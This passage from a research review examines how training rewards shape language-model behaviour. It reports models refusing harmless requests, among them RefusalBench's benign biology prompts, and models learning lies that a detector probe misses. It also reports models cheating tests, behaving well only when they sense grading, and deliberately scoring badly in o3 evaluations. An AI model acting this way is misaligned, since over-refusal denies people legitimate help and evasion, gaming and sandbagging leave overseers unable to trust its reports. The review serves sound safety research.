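With three runs per method, the experiment shows that the same score can accompany very different behavior, but not how often it does or which detector is better. Zhou and Tao also replaced one run that had collapsed into answers that passed no tests. Their penalty applied only to responses that scored above their group's average, which made low scores unusually easy to reach. The hidden tests revealed the difference between the runs. A therapist would similarly have to watch the boy herself instead of counting the rewards he had earned.

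### When training produced honesty

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) investigated which conditions lead to honesty and which lead to evasion. They built a dataset of 65,000 examples, each with background information, a user's question about it, a truthful answer, and a deceptive answer. In one example, a finance officer asks whether anything went wrong with an app, and the background information describes an incident. They trained a probe on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. A truthful answer scored 1 point, a lie that the probe detected scored −1, and a lie that it missed scored 2. This scoring represented the preferences of human raters who prefer a pleasing lie unless they are alerted to it.

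The Llama model trained with GRPO lied in 8% of its responses when the probe caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when the probe caught 57%. The change was abrupt, and most responses were deceptive when the probe caught less than about 70% of lies.

The model went on lying because it had learned to tell the lies that the probe missed, which were worth 2 points each. Random misses can't explain that threshold. If the probe caught a share $t$ of lies at random, a lie would be worth $2(1-t)-t = 2-3t$ points on average. Truth is worth 1, so honesty would score higher whenever the probe caught more than a third of lies. At 57%, a lie would be worth only 0.29 points on average.

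Undetected lies also received a higher reward than the truth when the probe caught 95% of lies, but the model remained mostly honest. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the data then contained too few undetected lies for the model to learn what they had in common. They expect that larger models might need fewer examples, in which case a detector would have to catch an even larger share of lies.

A second condition was how far the model could move from its starting point during training, which developers often limit with a penalty called *KL regularization*. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of responses, and a strong one brought lying close to zero. The strength of the penalty mattered much less with a probe that caught about 90% of lies.

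The third was whether the model could try out its own answers during training. Under *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a model learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers and never generates its own. For realistic detection rates, models trained this way lied in fewer than 25% of responses. Since reward can only strengthen behavior that occurs, they had little opportunity to discover which lies would escape detection. However, DPO usually produces less capable models than GRPO does.

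Jiang and colleagues' experiment is the clearest success with GRPO. Cheats made up 82% to 91% of passing solutions without a penalty and 1% to 5% with a strong one. Honest passing solutions also rose from at most 8% of attempts to about 30%, so the penalty did more than suppress cheating. A version of the model with nearly twice as many parameters did about as well. Cheating stayed below 3% even with a KL coefficient a thousand times smaller, so strong KL regularization was not essential.

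Their detector was unusually accurate, and they had trained it on more than 130,000 examples from the same model and the same kind of problem. When they replaced it with a detector that used only the words in the text, cheating fell at first, then returned to 46% of passing solutions in training. The original probe, which was no longer part of the reward, still caught 96% of those cheats. Keeping a second detector out of training worked here, whereas Wong and colleagues' spare judges had deteriorated along with the one in use. A detector that uses quite different information from the first may be less likely to make the same mistakes.

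### Small models and a task reward

The models in these experiments had about 1 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A larger model might learn to exploit a detector's weaknesses sooner, though probes also tend to work better on larger models. Most runs lasted no more than a few hundred steps, so evasion that takes longer to develop would not have shown up.

The researchers also knew what to look for, because they had built or chosen each loophole and could label every response correctly. They used this knowledge to train or calibrate their detectors. Jiang and colleagues had told the model that shortcuts were acceptable, and without such a prompt it took them in only 0.9% of responses. A developer who doesn't know how a model will misbehave can't measure $t$ or $f$ in advance.

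Knowing the loophole also led the researchers to measure fewer kinds of behavior. The main results cover cheating and success at the task, and nobody checked, for example, whether the coding model had become more sycophantic. These experiments therefore provide a lot of evidence about misbehavior that a detector was supposed to catch, but little about faults it was never meant to find, which are more like the boy's screaming.

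All these experiments combined the detector with another reward, for passing tests or pleasing a rater, and that other reward made cheating worthwhile. Rewarding only the absence of a flag would remove this incentive, along with any reason to do the task. The runs that ended with only wrong answers probably come closest to this case, because the graded penalty had grown almost as large as the reward for a correct answer.

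## Side effects reported in released language models

The many users of a released language model may notice an odd habit that a training experiment would miss. But the developer rarely has a second copy trained the same way without the suspected reward, so the evidence often resembles the clinical reports of untreated behavior.

### "I can't answer that"

One of Anthropic's first assistants gave evasive answers during training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how paid workers tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful, then picked the more harmful of two responses. Anthropic trained a second model to predict these choices and used its scores as the reward, so responses unlike the ones the workers had picked scored well.

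Many of the resulting assistants gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive. Some recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The researchers thought that a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. The model could learn from their data what to avoid, but not how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request.

This reward was close to DRO. A refusal earns it by containing nothing harmful, just as a person could earn a reward for not hitting himself by doing nothing for thirty seconds. The reward is also not accidental in Skinner's sense, because refusing makes it more likely. Suppose a third of a model's answers to dangerous requests contain something harmful. If the detector makes no mistakes, a refusal always earns the no-flag reward and an answer earns it two-thirds of the time. The contingency strength for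 refusing is the difference between these rates, +0.33.

For harmless requests, the contingency strength is close to zero because an ordinary answer is almost as unlikely to be flagged as a refusal. A no-flag reward therefore gives a model little direct reason to refuse a harmless question. The habit of refusing could still spread to harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, since the model uses the same parameters for both. Raters who mistook harmless answers for harmful ones would make this worse.

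Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, attributed the evasiveness to the workers' choices. They reported that after one objectionable question, the earlier assistant could get stuck giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. For a new assistant, people still judged helpfulness, but a language model replaced the workers in judging harm, comparing pairs of responses using written principles. One principle was to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

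Bai and colleagues found the new assistant "virtually never evasive". It usually explained why it objected to a harmful request instead of refusing to discuss it. But with too much training, it became overly harsh or answered most harmful prompts with a stock phrase telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The new reward had reduced one unplanned habit, evasiveness, but encouraged another. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

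These observations don't isolate the effect of the reward. Before receiving any rewards, the new assistant had learned to imitate revised responses that were rarely evasive. The earlier assistant had no such preparation. Bai and colleagues also described evasiveness without counting evasive responses. Some of the evasiveness was appropriate, since a model that declines to help with a crime, even curtly, has done what the workers wanted.

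### Paying for help as well as safety

OpenAI trained its models up to o3 to either comply with a request or refuse it, depending on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the model's choice could depend on wording. When a user asked o3 in dry, technical language for the electrical specifications to set off a pyrotechnic charge at a distance, it gave full details. It refused when the user asked for the same information but began with "Tell me how to light".

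Refusal training specifies refusing as the correct response to certain requests, much as DRA specifies an arm-tap, so it is not a pure no-flag reward. Over-refusal happens when the model mistakes a harmless request for one it was trained to refuse.

For GPT-5, OpenAI used *safe completions*, which reward the content of the answer instead of the decision to refuse. One grader gives a safety score $s$ from 0 to 1, and another gives a helpfulness score $h$ on the same scale. The reward is

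$$r = h \times s.$$

A response can earn helpfulness points indirectly by explaining a refusal well or suggesting a safe alternative. The table uses made-up scores to show how this differs from a no-flag reward.

| Response to a risky request | Safety | Helpfulness | No-flag reward | Safe-completion reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
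| General overview without dangerous details | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Full dangerous instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The no-flag reward is the same for all three safe responses, so it doesn't train the model to give the overview rather than the bare refusal. Multiplying the scores does, because the overview then gets a higher reward.

Yuan and colleagues compared a safe-completion model with a refusal-trained model. Both were versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. The reviewers found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons, the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%, and the two equally helpful in the rest.

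Few reports on released models include a comparison this well controlled. It is good evidence that changing the safety training can make a model more useful without making it less safe overall. The two versions differed in the examples they imitated as well as in their reward, so the reward formula may not explain all of the improvement. Safety also fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit activity, although Yuan and colleagues thought these extra failures were probably less serious.

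Helpfulness, as scored by an automatic grader, rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. The scale gave a bare refusal the lowest score and safety advice a higher one, so a model trained to add advice to its refusals would score higher even if the person asking had no use for the advice.

The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 is less informative about training methods. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 was also more capable and had different training data, and either difference could have contributed to the lower rate.

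### Over-refusal in 2026

How often models refuse harmless requests now depends heavily on the subject. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets. The older sets of harmless prompts that look dangerous were nearly saturated, so they no longer reveal much over-refusal.

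Biology is an exception. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested each model five times on each of 12 benign research prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 55 of these 60 trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 25. Both refused in all 120 trials with prompts not classed as benign. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro each refused at most once across all 180 trials.

Twelve prompts are too few to estimate how often biologists are refused. The high rates may also be deliberate, since a developer worried about biological weapons could decide to turn away many legitimate researchers to stop one dangerous user. Some developers also run a separate classifier that blocks requests, so Jordan recorded those blocks separately from the model's own refusals.

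In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that on coding tests related to cybersecurity, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused legitimate requests more often. A more cautious threshold for refusing would produce both changes, whether Anthropic chose it or it emerged from training.

A score that counts only refusals of harmful requests would hide refusals of harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that also counts how often models answer harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first. The index still gives more weight to refusing harmful requests, since it covers harms that almost everyone condemns.

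### Goblins

Evasiveness had an obvious connection to safety, but OpenAI had no reason to expect its models to start talking about goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin", mostly in metaphors, rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. Employees and users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

The first clue was a personality setting called "Nerdy", which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that setting.

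Factors other than training could explain that concentration. The setting instructed the model to be playful with language, and people who chose it may have been fonder of fantasy games. OpenAI then compared training responses that contained creature words with responses to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it gave higher scores to responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

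The behavior itself raised the score, although this was unintended, so training would be expected to strengthen the habit. Skinner's pigeons, by contrast, got food regardless of what they did.

The scoring procedure may have favored the word itself or playful writing that happened to include goblins. Training would make goblins more common either way. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same responses and scoring them again. OpenAI reports no such test, and gives neither the size of the advantage nor the number of datasets, so readers can't calculate how much of the increase the reward should have caused.

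The habit also spread beyond the setting where it earned rewards. Mentions of goblins without the Nerdy instruction rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. For example, if the share of responses mentioning goblins rose from 1% to 3% with the instruction, it might have risen from 0.02% to 0.06% without it. OpenAI drew these samples during training, so users' tastes can't explain the increase.

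OpenAI thinks that training models to imitate earlier responses made the spread worse, because imitation can strengthen a habit even when no reward favors it. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, and identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related habits, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy setting, removed the reward that favored goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less once the setting was gone. That drop did not test the effect of the reward, because withdrawing an instruction doesn't undo what a model has learned. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did without the setting, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool,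 Codex, to suppress the mentions.

A reversal design would require training the model again without the suspected reward and checking whether the goblins still appeared. Without that test, the best evidence is the comparison of responses to the same task, which makes a coincidence unlikely. The case shows that an unintended preference can survive full-scale training and reach later models, but the suspected reward was for a style that was present, not for the absence of flagged misbehavior.

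### Good behavior for the grader

The word "goblin" is easy to search for, but it is much harder to tell whether a model behaves well only when its input suggests it will be checked, like a boy who stops hitting himself only while the adult is in the room. Rewarding the model whenever the detector raises no flag strengthens that behavior as much as a real improvement, because the detector's output is the same in both cases.

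Researchers had already found that o3 sometimes remarked that a scenario looked like an alignment test, and that this recognition affected how often it misbehaved. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) investigated where this recognition came from. They use *metagaming* to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario itself.

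Researchers studied a part of o3's training that rewarded capabilities. During it, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This part came before any safety training, so a penalty for misbehavior there can't have caused the increase. If the researchers had looked only at what happened after safety training began, they could easily have blamed that training.

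Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase either. In one test, metagaming became steadily more common while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same. In another, awareness of being tested rose when the researchers told the model that a high score would block its deployment, but not when they told it that a low score would do so.

OpenAI then gave o3 safety training using *deliberative alignment*, which teaches a model to reason about written policies before it answers, so the training did more than reward the model for not being flagged. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the model at the end of capabilities training with the released version. In one test, the model is under pressure to falsify records of values that exceed a limit. In the other, it can deliberately do badly to avoid the consequences of a high score.

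| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming at release | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring badly | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The first row could show a plain success, in which the model became honest and stopped considering how to satisfy a grader. It could also mean that the model still considers the grader but no longer writes this down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya have not settled which is right, and a before-and-after comparison can't distinguish them because both explanations predict the same two declines.

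In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks, so that they didn't have to rely on what a model writes about its motives. The first copy's texts described a grader that rewards a certain way of writing code and a developer that prefers the opposite. The second copy's texts reversed the two preferences. If the first copy then wrote code in that way 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap of 50 percentage points would measure how far the model followed the grader's preference over the developer's.

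The gap tended to grow over o3's capabilities training. It stayed small when the researchers set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the developer, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on a model that others had trained to reward hack. That model's gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

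A further experiment used documents in which the grader rewarded completing a task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, or the reverse. One test asked the model to promise not to use a forbidden tool that it needed to finish its work. What the model had learned about the grader affected whether it kept such promises much more late in training than early in training. A test involving falsified records gave the same result.

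The two copies differed only in the documents they had learned from, so the result is causal evidence that a model's honesty in a test can depend on what it expects to be rewarded. But both copies were versions of o3 from before safety training, and the extra documents had altered them further, so the result doesn't show that the released model was honest only to satisfy the grader.

Written metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in one sample and 0.01% of OpenAI's internal Codex conversations in another; the two samples involved different models. Neither count would include metagaming by a model that had learned not to write such reasoning down.
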